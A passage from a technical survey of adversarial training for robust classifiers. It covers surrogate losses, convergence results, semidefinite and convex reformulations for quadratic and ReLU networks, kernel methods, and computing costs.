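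This cannot happen with the hinge loss and two classes. Where the loss is positive, a lower signed score means a higher loss, so any perturbation that attains a positive maximum also minimises the signed score. If any permitted perturbation makes the signed score negative, the maximum loss exceeds 1 and every maximiser also makes the score negative. If the maximum loss is zero, every permitted perturbation gives zero loss and none flips the prediction. It cannot happen with two-class cross-entropy either. The example needs a third class because only then can the probability lost by the correct class be split between rivals so that neither overtakes it.

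If the inner maximisation is exact, a surrogate loss can still bound the robust error, contrary to Robey and colleagues' further claim that using a surrogate voids all guarantees on the trained classifier's robustness. When a classifier mislabels an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. The robust error is therefore at most the expected worst-case cross-entropy divided by ln 2, for any number of classes. The bound may be loose, and it doesn't hold for a loss computed with an inexact attack.

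Their attack, BETA, maximises f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) for each wrong class j, where f_j is the score of class j, and keeps the perturbation with the largest value. If this value is positive, the prediction is wrong. With two classes whose scores are f/2 and −f/2, the difference is −y f(x + δ), so BETA is then the same as the attack on the signed score described above.

On nine strong CIFAR10 networks, with the change to each pixel limited, BETA's estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's. BETA also reduced robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls late in training. Against a ten-step attack, the accuracy of networks trained with ten-step PGD fell from 46.7% at their best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end, while that of networks trained with ten-step BETA fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. The best checkpoints were similar, so stopping PGD training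 early gives most of the benefit. BETA takes more computation because it has to run an attack for each of the nine wrong classes.

### The reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora also give the adversary and the learner different losses, but for two classes. The learner minimises the logistic loss ℓ(s) = ln(1 + e^(−s)) of the signed score s, and the adversary maximises its reflection,

ℓ₋(s) = −ℓ(−s) = −ln(1 + e^s).

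This function is concave and never exceeds the error count. The logistic loss and its reflection both decrease as the signed score increases, so they have the same worst perturbations. Their gradients point in the same direction but have different lengths. At a signed score of 5, the slope of the logistic loss is −0.0067 and the slope of its reflection is −0.9933. The reflected loss therefore gives the attack a large gradient when the classifier is confidently correct, and a small one only once it is confidently wrong.

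The same reflection turns the hinge loss into −[1 + s]₊, which is flat only below −1. An attack using this loss can move away from a correct prediction but may stop at a misclassified input that is not the worst one.

In a test on handwritten 0s and 1s with an L2 budget of 2, an ordinarily trained network had an error of 0.3% under an attack on the logistic loss and 25.6% under the reflected version. After adversarial training with the logistic attack, these errors were 0.2% and 3.4%; after training with the reflected attack, they were 0.0% and 0.8%. Both attacks used raw gradients, so dividing by the gradient's length would probably remove most of the difference between them. Consistent with this, reflection had almost no effect on attacks that use only the signs of the gradient. It also made little difference to training on all ten CIFAR10 classes.

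Mianjy and Arora prove that this form of training converges for networks with one hidden layer of m leaky ReLU units, which output z for z ≥ 0 and az for z < 0, where 0 < a ≤ 1. Training changes only the hidden layer's weights W, and each unit's output weight stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. Three assumptions concern the data:

- every input has length at most r
- some unit vector v satisfies y v·x ≥ γ > 0 for every example
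- the L2 budget ε is smaller than γ

A linear classifier could therefore already achieve zero robust error. The proof counts an example as an error only if some permitted perturbation brings the signed score below −β, after scaling W to length 1. The threshold β must be at least 2ε(1 − a). For suitable initial weights and training step size, at most

128(r + ε)² / ((γ − ε)² a² τ²)

training steps, each on a new example, produce at least one network whose expected error of this kind is at most 2τ. Each training step needs at least 8ε²/(ατ) attack steps, with α at most 1/||W||².

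When a = 1, the network is linear, β can be zero, and the result bounds the ordinary robust error. For r = 1, γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives an upper bound of 6.2 million training steps to reach a robust error of 10%. Raising ε to 0.15 increases the bound to 27 million.

The guarantee is much weaker for a strongly nonlinear network. With W scaled to length 1, a perturbation of length ε can change the score by at most ε, so it cannot bring a correct prediction's signed score below −ε. If a is less than 1/2, however, β is greater than ε, so the theorem counts only inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Mianjy and Arora note that smaller output weights allow a smaller β, but they also shrink the scores by the same factor, so the limitation remains. They describe a guarantee with β = 0 for nonlinear networks as an open problem.

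### Convergence for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the exact attack and the robust hinge loss give a stronger result by a short argument. Make the same three assumptions about the training data, leave out the offset and start from w = 0. Go through the examples repeatedly, and whenever an example's worst score is below 1, add ηy(x + δ) to w, where δ is its worst perturbation. Each update raises v·w by at least η(γ − ε), because the perturbation can lower y v·x by at most ε. It raises ||w||² by at most 2η + η²(r + ε)², because the worst score was below 1. Since v·w is at most ||w||, the number of updates is at most

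(2/η + (r + ε)²)/(γ − ε)².

After that, every example has a worst score of at least 1 and the robust hinge loss is zero. In the earlier four-point example, γ = 1 and r = √5. With η = 1, the bound is 37 updates at ε = 0.5 and 1,183 at ε = 0.9. This is the classical argument for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Mianjy and Arora adapt the argument to networks. They credit Charles and colleagues (2019) and Li and colleagues with robust generalisation guarantees for linear models on data separable with a margin.

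Convergence depends on taking gradient steps. If the learner instead refits the classifier completely to the current perturbed data before the adversary moves again, which is called a best-response scheme, training may not converge even for a linear classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this in a model with robust and non-robust features. The game still has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own, and its classifier is robust.

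A single example can produce a cycle. Let x = (1, 0) have label +1, let ε = 0.9, and restrict w to length 1. The best weight vector is (1, 0), which has a distance margin of 1 and withstands every attack. Suppose w starts 1° away from it. The adversary subtracts 0.9w from x, and the learner minimises the hinge loss on the perturbed input by pointing w directly at it, about 9° to the other side of (1, 0). The next two updates put w at about 52° and 58°, still switching sides each time, and the angle settles at about 56°. The distance margin there is 0.56, which is less than ε, so the adversary can flip the prediction. If the learner instead adds η(x + δ) to w and rescales it to length 1, with η below 1/0.9, w converges to (1, 0).

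Gradient descent with large steps can also converge slowly. Feng and Paudice study logistic loss when the perturbation of each feature has its own limit and the data stay separable under attack. They prove that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest robust margin, whereas Li and colleagues had required step sizes exponentially small in the dimension. After t steps, the error in the direction is at most of order ln ln t/ln t, and on one data set with two examples it approaches exactly this value. This is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

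The loss falls at a rate of about 1/t on any fixed data set, but the constant depends on the data. For any perturbation limit and any number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the loss after T steps exceeds its infimum by an amount that depends only on the limit. The loss also increases at infinitely many steps. In ordinary logistic regression, however, the loss eventually falls at every step, and large steps can speed up convergence. The slow-convergence result relies on a separate limit on each feature and does not directly apply to the L2 ball.

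Sabelli studies L2 perturbations, with squared and logistic losses on Gaussian data and a new example at every step. For squared loss with a single Gaussian class and no label noise, no constant step size guarantees that the weights move steadily towards the minimiser of the robust loss. Individual perturbed examples still have nonzero gradients at that minimiser, so the weights keep moving. In ordinary least squares, by contrast, every example has a zero gradient at the true weights. Up to constant factors, the loss under attack evolves like that of ordinary least squares with a step size and L2 penalty that change during training.

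Individual examples can also still have nonzero gradients at the minimum when the minimum robust hinge loss is positive, as it is when the classes overlap. If each step then uses one example and the step size is constant, the weights generally keep fluctuating around the minimum. They settle only if the step size shrinks.

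## Reformulations that make the problem tractable

After adversarial training with projected gradient attacks, we cannot be sure that the attack found the worst perturbation or that training found the best parameters. Reformulations remove some of this uncertainty by changing the problem. An exact reformulation has the same minimum as the original problem, and its solution can be converted into a classifier that attains that minimum. An upper bound replaces each worst-case loss with a quantity that is at least as large but easier to compute. If the bound is small, the robust loss is also small, but the classifier that minimises the bound may not minimise the robust loss. A local approximation replaces the score near each training input with its tangent at that input. The resulting loss is accurate when ε is small enough, but at a given ε it can be higher or lower than the true robust loss.

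### Quadratic networks and the S-lemma

For a fixed quadratic classifier, the trust-region method finds the lowest value of the signed score q(δ) = δ·Aδ + b·δ + c over the L2 ball. Training also needs a condition that is convex in the classifier's parameters. The S-lemma, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, supplies one. It states that q(δ) ≥ s for every ||δ|| ≤ ε if and only if some λ ≥ 0 makes the matrix

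M = [ A + λI, b/2 ; bᵀ/2, c − s − λε² ]

positive semidefinite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalue. The semicolon separates the upper block row from the last row.

For the vector v = (δ, 1),

v·Mv = q(δ) − s + λ(||δ||² − ε²).

If M is positive semidefinite, the right side is never negative. Inside the ball its last term is at most zero, so q(δ) ≥ s. For the converse, suppose that q ≥ s throughout the ball, and let δ* be the worst perturbation, with λ from the trust-region conditions. By those conditions, δ* minimises q(δ) + λ||δ||² over all δ, and λ(||δ*||² − ε²) = 0. Hence v·Mv ≥ q(δ*) − s ≥ 0 for every δ. Rescaling v extends this inequality to all vectors with a nonzero last entry, and continuity extends it to the remaining vectors, so M is positive semidefinite.

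For the earlier score 1 − x₁² − 4x₂² at the input (0, 0.1) with ε = 0.5, λ was 4.8 and the worst score was −0.44. With this λ, the part of M that involves s has the rows (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, −0.24 − s). It is positive semidefinite when 0.8(−0.24 − s) ≥ 0.16, or s ≤ −0.44, so the largest s that the matrix condition allows is exactly the worst score.

A, b, c, s and λ all enter M linearly, and an average of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. The condition therefore defines a convex set of classifiers, levels and multipliers. We can give each example its own level sᵢ and minimise the average of [1 − sᵢ]₊. Raising sᵢ never increases the loss, so at the optimum we can take sᵢ to be the example's worst score.

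Kuelbs and colleagues apply this to the network f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ h(uⱼ·x), where h(t) = 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47 is a quadratic approximation to ReLU. They fix ||uⱼ|| = 1 for every neuron and add the penalty β Σⱼ |αⱼ| to the average robust hinge loss. The problem is not convex in (uⱼ, αⱼ) because the score multiplies output weights by functions of the hidden weights.

It becomes convex after a change of variables. Append a 1 to each uⱼ to get ūⱼ. Let P be the sum of αⱼ ūⱼūⱼᵀ over neurons with positive output weights, let N be the sum of |αⱼ| ūⱼūⱼᵀ over the others, and let Z = P − N. Write Z₁ for the upper-left d × d block of Z, Z₂ for the first d entries of its last column and Z₃ for its last diagonal entry, and similarly for P and N. Then

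f(x) = 0.09 x·Z₁x + 0.5 Z₂·x + 0.47 Z₃,

which is linear in P and N. The penalty is β(P₃ + N₃), and the unit-length condition implies that the trace of P₁ equals P₃ and the trace of N₁ equals N₃. Training becomes

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − sᵢ]₊ + β(P₃ + N₃)

over positive semidefinite P and N with these traces, subject to the S-lemma condition for every example. This is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem with linear constraints on matrices that must be positive semidefinite.

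This reformulation is exact if the original network has enough neurons. Every network yields a P and an N with the same objective, so the programme's minimum cannot be higher than the network's. Conversely, a decomposition by Bartan and Pilanci splits any admissible P or N into as many unit-length neurons as its rank, so an optimal solution of the programme gives a network with rank P + rank N neurons, at most 2(d + 1). The two minima agree if the original network has at least that many. Kuelbs and colleagues use duality to prove the first half, but the direct argument is enough. The proof relies on the unit-length condition and the absolute-value penalty, and does not cover the usual penalty on squared weights.

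They solved the programme for a breast cancer data set with a training radius of 1.5 and compared the result with that of ordinary convex training of the same kind of network.

| Attack size per feature | Accuracy, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 0.7 | 82.1% | 44.3% |
| 0.9 | 76.4% | 15.0% |

Training used an L2 ball, but the attack used an L∞ limit, which bounds the change to each feature separately. Changing all d features by 0.9 gives a perturbation of L2 length 0.9√d, which exceeds 1.5 for three or more features. The gain at 0.9 is therefore evidence that robustness carried over to larger perturbations of another shape, but it does not test the L2 guarantee. The attack also took only one gradient step, so a stronger attack could lower the figures in both columns. An exact L2 test was available for this network,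 because the S-lemma also gives a semidefinite programme for the distance from an input to the decision boundary.

Using that programme, Kuelbs and colleagues found that the average distance rose with the training radius up to about 1.5, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%. Above a radius of 2.3, the network predicted the same class for every input, much as a linear classifier ends up with w = 0 when the budget is too large. On a second data set, of radar signals, robust training lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 80.3% and raised accuracy under an attack of 0.25 per feature from 52.1% to 64.8%.

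### ReLU networks and activation patterns

The activation pattern of a ReLU neuron with weights u is the set of training examples x for which u·x is positive. With the pattern fixed, the neuron's output on those examples is linear in u. Pilanci and Ergen used this in 2020 to turn ordinary training of a network with one hidden layer into a convex programme. They list every pattern that some u can produce and give pattern i two vectors, vᵢ⁺ for positive output weights and vᵢ⁻ for negative ones. The score at example k is then θₖ·xₖ, where θₖ is the sum of vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻ over the patterns that include example k.

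Each vector must produce its own pattern, so xₖ·v must be at least zero where the pattern is active and at most zero elsewhere. Multiplying uⱼ by a positive constant and dividing αⱼ by the same constant leaves the neuron's output unchanged, and the usual penalty (β/2) Σⱼ (||uⱼ||² + αⱼ²) is smallest when ||uⱼ|| = |αⱼ|, so the penalty becomes β Σᵢ (||vᵢ⁺|| + ||vᵢ⁻||). For ordinary training, this reformulation is exact if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 neurons always suffice.

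Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, extend the approach to adversarial training. A perturbation can switch a neuron on or off, and the linear formula for the score then fails. The robust programme prevents this by requiring every neuron to keep its state throughout every ball:

xₖ·v ≥ ε||v|| where the pattern is active, and xₖ·v ≤ −ε||v|| elsewhere.

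The score is then linear over each ball, so the closed form for linear classifiers gives the worst-case loss [1 − yₖ θₖ·xₖ + ε||θₖ||]₊. The objective and the constraints are convex.

For a network that satisfies the constraints, this loss is exact. But the constraints exclude networks whose neurons switch inside a ball, so the programme's minimum is an upper bound on the lowest robust objective of a wide enough network. This bound can be loose. Suppose the inputs (3, 0) and (0.1, 0) have label +1, (−3, 0) has label −1, ε = 0.5 and the neurons have no offset. Every neuron's boundary passes through the origin, which is inside the ball around (0.1, 0), so every vector v must be zero and the average loss is 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute 0.4x₁, which has worst scores of 1, −0.16 and 1 and an average robust loss of 0.39. If the penalty β is small enough, the programme's minimum is therefore much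 higher than this network's robust objective.

The full list of patterns is also too long for most data. If the matrix of training inputs has rank r, the number of patterns is at most

2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r.

For 100 examples and r = 10, this bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵. Bai and colleagues instead sample patterns by drawing random vectors a and recording which inputs have xₖ·a ≥ 0, then solve the programme for the distinct patterns they find. Using fewer patterns restricts the network further, so the robust programme remains an upper bound, but its solution is no longer guaranteed to be optimal over all patterns.

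With sampled patterns, the guarantee is probabilistic and concerns ordinary training. For 1,000 examples, sampling about 20,000 patterns gives 90% confidence that one more random pattern has at most a 10% chance of lowering the minimum. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly bound the gap to the full programme. A useful but rarely sampled pattern could still be missing. In their experiments, far fewer patterns than examples were enough to train accurate classifiers.

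Sampling has another drawback in the robust programme, because some patterns come only from vectors whose boundaries pass within ε of a training input. For these patterns, nonzero vectors can satisfy the original constraints, but only v = 0 satisfies the robust ones. Kuelbs and colleagues replace the constraints with penalties so that standard gradient software can train the model, and they report negligible violations. However, any violation makes the closed form unreliable, because a neuron may switch on or off inside the perturbation ball.

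They also retrained the last two layers of an image classifier on CIFAR10. The original classifier was 17% accurate under an attack of 8/255 per pixel. Retraining on 1% of the images raised this to 31% with a quadratic network but left it at 17% with a ReLU network, which reached 40% when trained on the full set. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 94%. The perturbation sets surrounded the features computed by the earlier layers, so they give no guarantee for a ball of images. The baseline was sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs a network's weights during training, rather than projected gradient training on perturbed images.

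These programmes make the whole training problem convex. Bai and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that use linear or semidefinite relaxations only to bound the effect of the worst perturbation. Those methods can prove that a trained network is robust, but minimising the bound over the network's weights is still non-convex.

### Moving the ball into feature space

A kernel K(x, x′) equals the dot product φ(x)·φ(x′) for some map φ into a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. The score of a kernel SVM, f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, is linear in φ(x). If the adversary could add any vector of length at most ρ to φ(x), the derivation for linear classifiers would apply unchanged and give the loss

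[1 − y f(x) + ρ||w||]₊.

The real adversary moves x, not φ(x), so we need a ρ large enough to cover every result. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−g||x − x′||²), every φ(x) has length 1, and

||φ(x + δ) − φ(x)||² = K(x + δ, x + δ) + K(x, x) − 2K(x + δ, x) = 2 − 2 exp(−g||δ||²).

This grows with ||δ||, so the smallest sufficient radius is

ρ = √(2 − 2 exp(−gε²)).

At g = 1 and ε = 0.5, exp(−0.25) is 0.779 and ρ is about 0.665. Every permitted input perturbation maps into the feature ball, so the new loss is an upper bound on the robust hinge loss. Xu and colleagues proved a general version for kernels that decrease with distance.

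With a penalty on ||w||, the problem also has a solution whose w is a linear combination of the training points φ(xᵢ), even in infinitely many dimensions. This is because removing the part of w perpendicular to these points shortens w without changing any training score. That leaves only n coefficients and an offset to find, so the cone programme for linear classifiers applies. The input-ball problem lacks this guarantee, because its loss depends on scores at perturbed inputs outside the training set.

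This reformulation is pessimistic because the ball contains points that correspond to no input. The points φ(x + δ) form a curved surface on the unit sphere, but the ball also includes the point reached by moving straight along −yw, which usually lies off the sphere. The deduction ρ||w|| is also the same for every example, however flat the score is near it.

For example, the function f(x) = exp(−||x||²) has w = φ(0) and ||w|| = 1. For an input at the origin with label +1, the worst perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the score from 1 to 0.779. The feature ball allows the score to fall to 0.335, a drop three times as large. At ε = 0.1, the true drop is 0.010 and the allowed drop is 0.141, so the relative error grows as ε shrinks.

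The bound is useless when gε² is large. Without an offset, the signed score y f(x) is at most ||w||, because every φ(x) has length 1. Once gε² reaches ln 2, ρ is at least 1, so every lower bound y f(x) − ρ||w|| is at most zero. With g = 1, this happens at ε ≈ 0.83, whatever the training data.

Training can fail at much smaller ε. As in the linear case, w = 0 is optimal when ρ is at least the length of the mean of yᵢφ(xᵢ). For 100 training inputs so far apart that their kernel values are almost zero, this length is 0.1. At g = 1, the trained classifier is useless for every ε above about 0.07, even if the inputs are much farther apart than that. A wider kernel, with a smaller g, reduces ρ but also limits how sharply the score can change between classes.

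### Three ways to train kernel machines

Wu and colleagues minimise ½||w||² plus a constant C times the average feature-ball hinge loss. They call this an equivalent form of adversarial training. That is true when the perturbation ball is in feature space, but for perturbations of the input, their objective is an upper bound.

Wu and colleagues show how to train without computing the whole kernel matrix, which takes on the order of n²d operations. Each step draws one training example and one random feature √2 cos(ω·x + c), where the distribution of ω depends on the kernel and c is a random angle. The product of a feature's values at two inputs equals their kernel value on average, so a single feature gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. The method stores the random seeds rather than the features. Wu and colleagues prove that the error after t steps falls as 1/t, under assumptions that include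 bounded kernels and features.

They give the reduced complexity as order td. However, step i of their algorithm evaluates the score using all i − 1 earlier features, so t training steps take on the order of t²d operations in total. The method therefore takes less computation than the full kernel matrix only if it needs fewer steps than there are examples. They report that it withstands several kinds of attack and trains about as efficiently as the corresponding non-robust method.

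In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) use the same relaxation for regression, where y is a number to predict. With no offset and the squared loss, the largest loss in the feature ball is (|y − f(x)| + ρ||w||)². They minimise it by solving a sequence of kernel ridge regressions (least-squares problems with a penalty on ||w||²) and reweighting the examples after each one. Their theory also suggests a default radius, proportional to 1/√n, that can be set without knowing the noise level.

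Their experiments compare this relaxation with training on perturbed inputs. The scores below are R² on a data set of abalone measurements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | L2 attack, 0.1 | L∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Input perturbations, L2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Feature ball, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
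| Feature ball, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

On all five data sets that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, training with the default feature ball did better under an L2 attack of radius 0.1 than ridge regression or training on perturbed inputs, by 0.02 to 0.12 over the best alternative. Minimising an upper bound on the robust training loss can't achieve a lower value of that loss than minimising it exactly, so the difference must come from optimisation, the choice of radius or generalisation to test data. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-ball problem is easier to optimise. The input-trained model scores almost the same as ridge regression, which is consistent with that explanation. They tested only regression and leave classification to future work.

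Their table of protected input radii is wrong for the Gaussian kernel because the derivation treats 2 − 2K as the distance in feature space, when it is the squared distance. For g = 1 and ρ = 0.1, their formula gives a protected radius of 0.23 instead of the correct 0.07. The general theorem and the training method don't depend on this formula.

Yadav and colleagues keep the perturbation in input space but use a first-order approximation. For small ε and an L2 ball, the worst loss is approximately

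ℓ(f(x)) + ε |ℓ′(f(x))| ||∇f(x)||.

The term ε|ℓ′| ||∇f(x)|| is not convex in f. Replacing |ℓ′| with a constant upper bound L gives the penalty Lε||∇f(x)||, which is convex because the gradient of f depends linearly on f. The solution is a linear combination of the kernel and its derivatives at the training points, with n(d + 1) coefficients for n points in d dimensions.

The result bounds only the linearised loss, although it is described as an upper bound on the robust loss. The table compares the predicted fall in the score exp(−||x||²) with the true fall, for ε = 0.5 and label +1.

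| Distance of input from origin | True fall | Feature ball | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.221 | 0.665 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.376 | 0.665 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.665 | 0.0004 |

The tangent approximation adapts to the slope at each input, unlike the feature ball. But at a peak of the signed score the gradient is zero, so the approximation deducts nothing, even though a perturbation can lower the score. Adding a curvature term restores the guarantee. With a Gaussian kernel, the second derivative of f along any line is at most 2√3 g||w|| in magnitude, so deducting ε||∇f(x)|| + √3 gε²||w|| from the signed score gives a valid lower bound on the score under any perturbation of size up to ε. At ε = 0.1, g = 1 and ||w|| = 1, the curvature term is 0.017, while the feature ball deducts 0.141 everywhere.

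Yadav and colleagues assume a twice differentiable loss, which excludes the hinge. For two classes, however, one can linearise the score instead of the loss, which gives [1 − y f(x) + ε||∇f(x)||]₊. This is convex in f without needing the constant L, and for a linear classifier it is exactly the robust hinge loss. Their experiments use logistic loss and limit the perturbation of each pixel separately. They report that this training made Gaussian kernel classifiers more robust than ordinary training did. For more than two classes, they reduce the number of coefficients with a restriction that makes the problem non-convex again.

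### Are kernel machines robust without adversarial training?

Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines are more robust than ordinarily trained networks, based on tests with five image data sets and three tabular ones. On images, they limited the size of perturbations in the L2 and L∞ norms. They ran two projected gradient attacks and reported the more damaging result, and they also ran an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. They tested both fully connected and convolutional networks, and chose each model by its accuracy on unperturbed validation data.

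One of the largest differences was in distinguishing two classes of clothing under perturbations of up to 20/255 per pixel, where a Gaussian kernel classifier with logistic loss was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than a fully connected network. Under L2 attacks on the full clothing data set, kernel ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel, which falls off more sharply than the Gaussian near each training point, performed about as well as networks trained against L2 perturbations of length 1.

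The kernel alone does not explain the result. Under a limit of 40/255 on handwritten Japanese characters, Gaussian kernel classifiers with different losses had very different accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | 73.4% |
| Convolutional network, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel, hinge loss (SVM) | 16.2% |
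| Gaussian kernel, squared loss | 12.5% |

The SVM did worse than both adversarially trained networks. The logistic model did far better, but its clean accuracy was lower than that of almost all the others. If the networks trained at 8/255, as they did on the clothing images, the test limit was also five times their training limit.

Earlier evidence on the robustness of SVMs is mixed. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis by Wang that found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, and work by Han and Rubinstein that made Gaussian SVMs substantially more robust by carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness. In Yadav and colleagues' own tests, less smooth kernels and shorter length scales also increased robustness. This suggests that different kernel settings explain part of the disagreement, although it could also mean that attacks work less well on some settings.

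A narrow Gaussian kernel makes the score almost flat far from the training points, so the gradients there give a gradient attack little guidance. The attack that estimates gradients from outputs can also stall there. However, it substantially reduced the apparent robustness of classifiers that approximate a Laplacian kernel with random features, which showed that their gradients were misleading. Yadav and colleagues found no sign of this problem in the other models.

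They list five limitations. Their attacks were designed for neural networks and may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, though they consider this unlikely. They tested only norm-bounded attacks on images and used relatively simple data sets. They offer no theoretical guarantee and do not fully explain why gradient attacks fail on random-feature models. On CIFAR10, the hardest of their image sets, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by at most about 4 points in the pairs of classes they tested. A small convolutional network matched the kernel machines under L2 attacks and beat them under L∞ attacks.

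The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that some kernel classifiers, especially those with logistic loss, withstand these attacks better than ordinarily trained small networks on simple images. The feature ball could provide a partial check that doesn't depend on any attack. With two classes and a Gaussian kernel, a prediction is provably safe if y f(x) exceeds ρ||w||, and computing ||w|| requires only the kernel matrix. Because the bound is pessimistic, an input that fails this test may still be safe.

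### Computing costs and problem sizes

The main obstacle is the number of features for the semidefinite programme, the number of patterns for the ReLU programme, and the number of examples for kernel methods.

| Method | Relation to L2 robust training | Main unknowns or constraints | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic network, semidefinite programme | exact under the width and norm conditions | n matrix conditions of size d + 1 | polynomial, but high |
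| ReLU network, all patterns | upper bound | two vectors for each pattern | exponential in the rank r |
| ReLU network, sampled patterns | upper bound if the constraints hold | two vectors for each sampled pattern | about n²d² per iteration for ordinary training with squared loss |
| Kernel machine, feature ball | upper bound | n coefficients | about n³ for each ridge regression |
| Kernel SVM, random features | noisy minimisation of the feature-ball bound | one new coefficient per step | about t²d for t steps |
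| Kernel machine, tangent | local approximation | n(d + 1) coefficients | memory of order n(d + 1) |

With 500 examples and 30 features, the semidefinite programme has 500 matrix conditions with 496 distinct entries each, or 248,000 entries in total. With 10,000 images of 784 pixels, the total is about 3 billion. Kuelbs and colleagues solved the small problems with a general-purpose conic solver and switched to gradient training for the image classifier, which gives up the guarantee of reaching the global minimum.

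The ReLU programme is far more sensitive to the rank of the data. Bai and colleagues give an operation count of d³r³(n/r)^(3r) for a standard interior-point method, which is 10³⁶ for 100 examples with d = r = 10. Their faster algorithm for sampled patterns takes about n²d² operations per iteration, or 10⁶ for the same data, ignoring constants. Nearly all of the reduction comes from using a sample of the patterns instead of all of them.

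For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, a full kernel matrix has 3.6 billion entries, and a ridge regression, which takes time cubic in the number of images, needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. The tangent method has 47 million coefficients for two classes. Yadav and colleagues avoid storing the kernel matrix by evaluating the score and its gradient on only a small batch of examples at each step. Ribeiro and colleagues mention low-rank approximations of the kernel matrix and approximate solvers that run in quadratic time, but did not test them for this problem.
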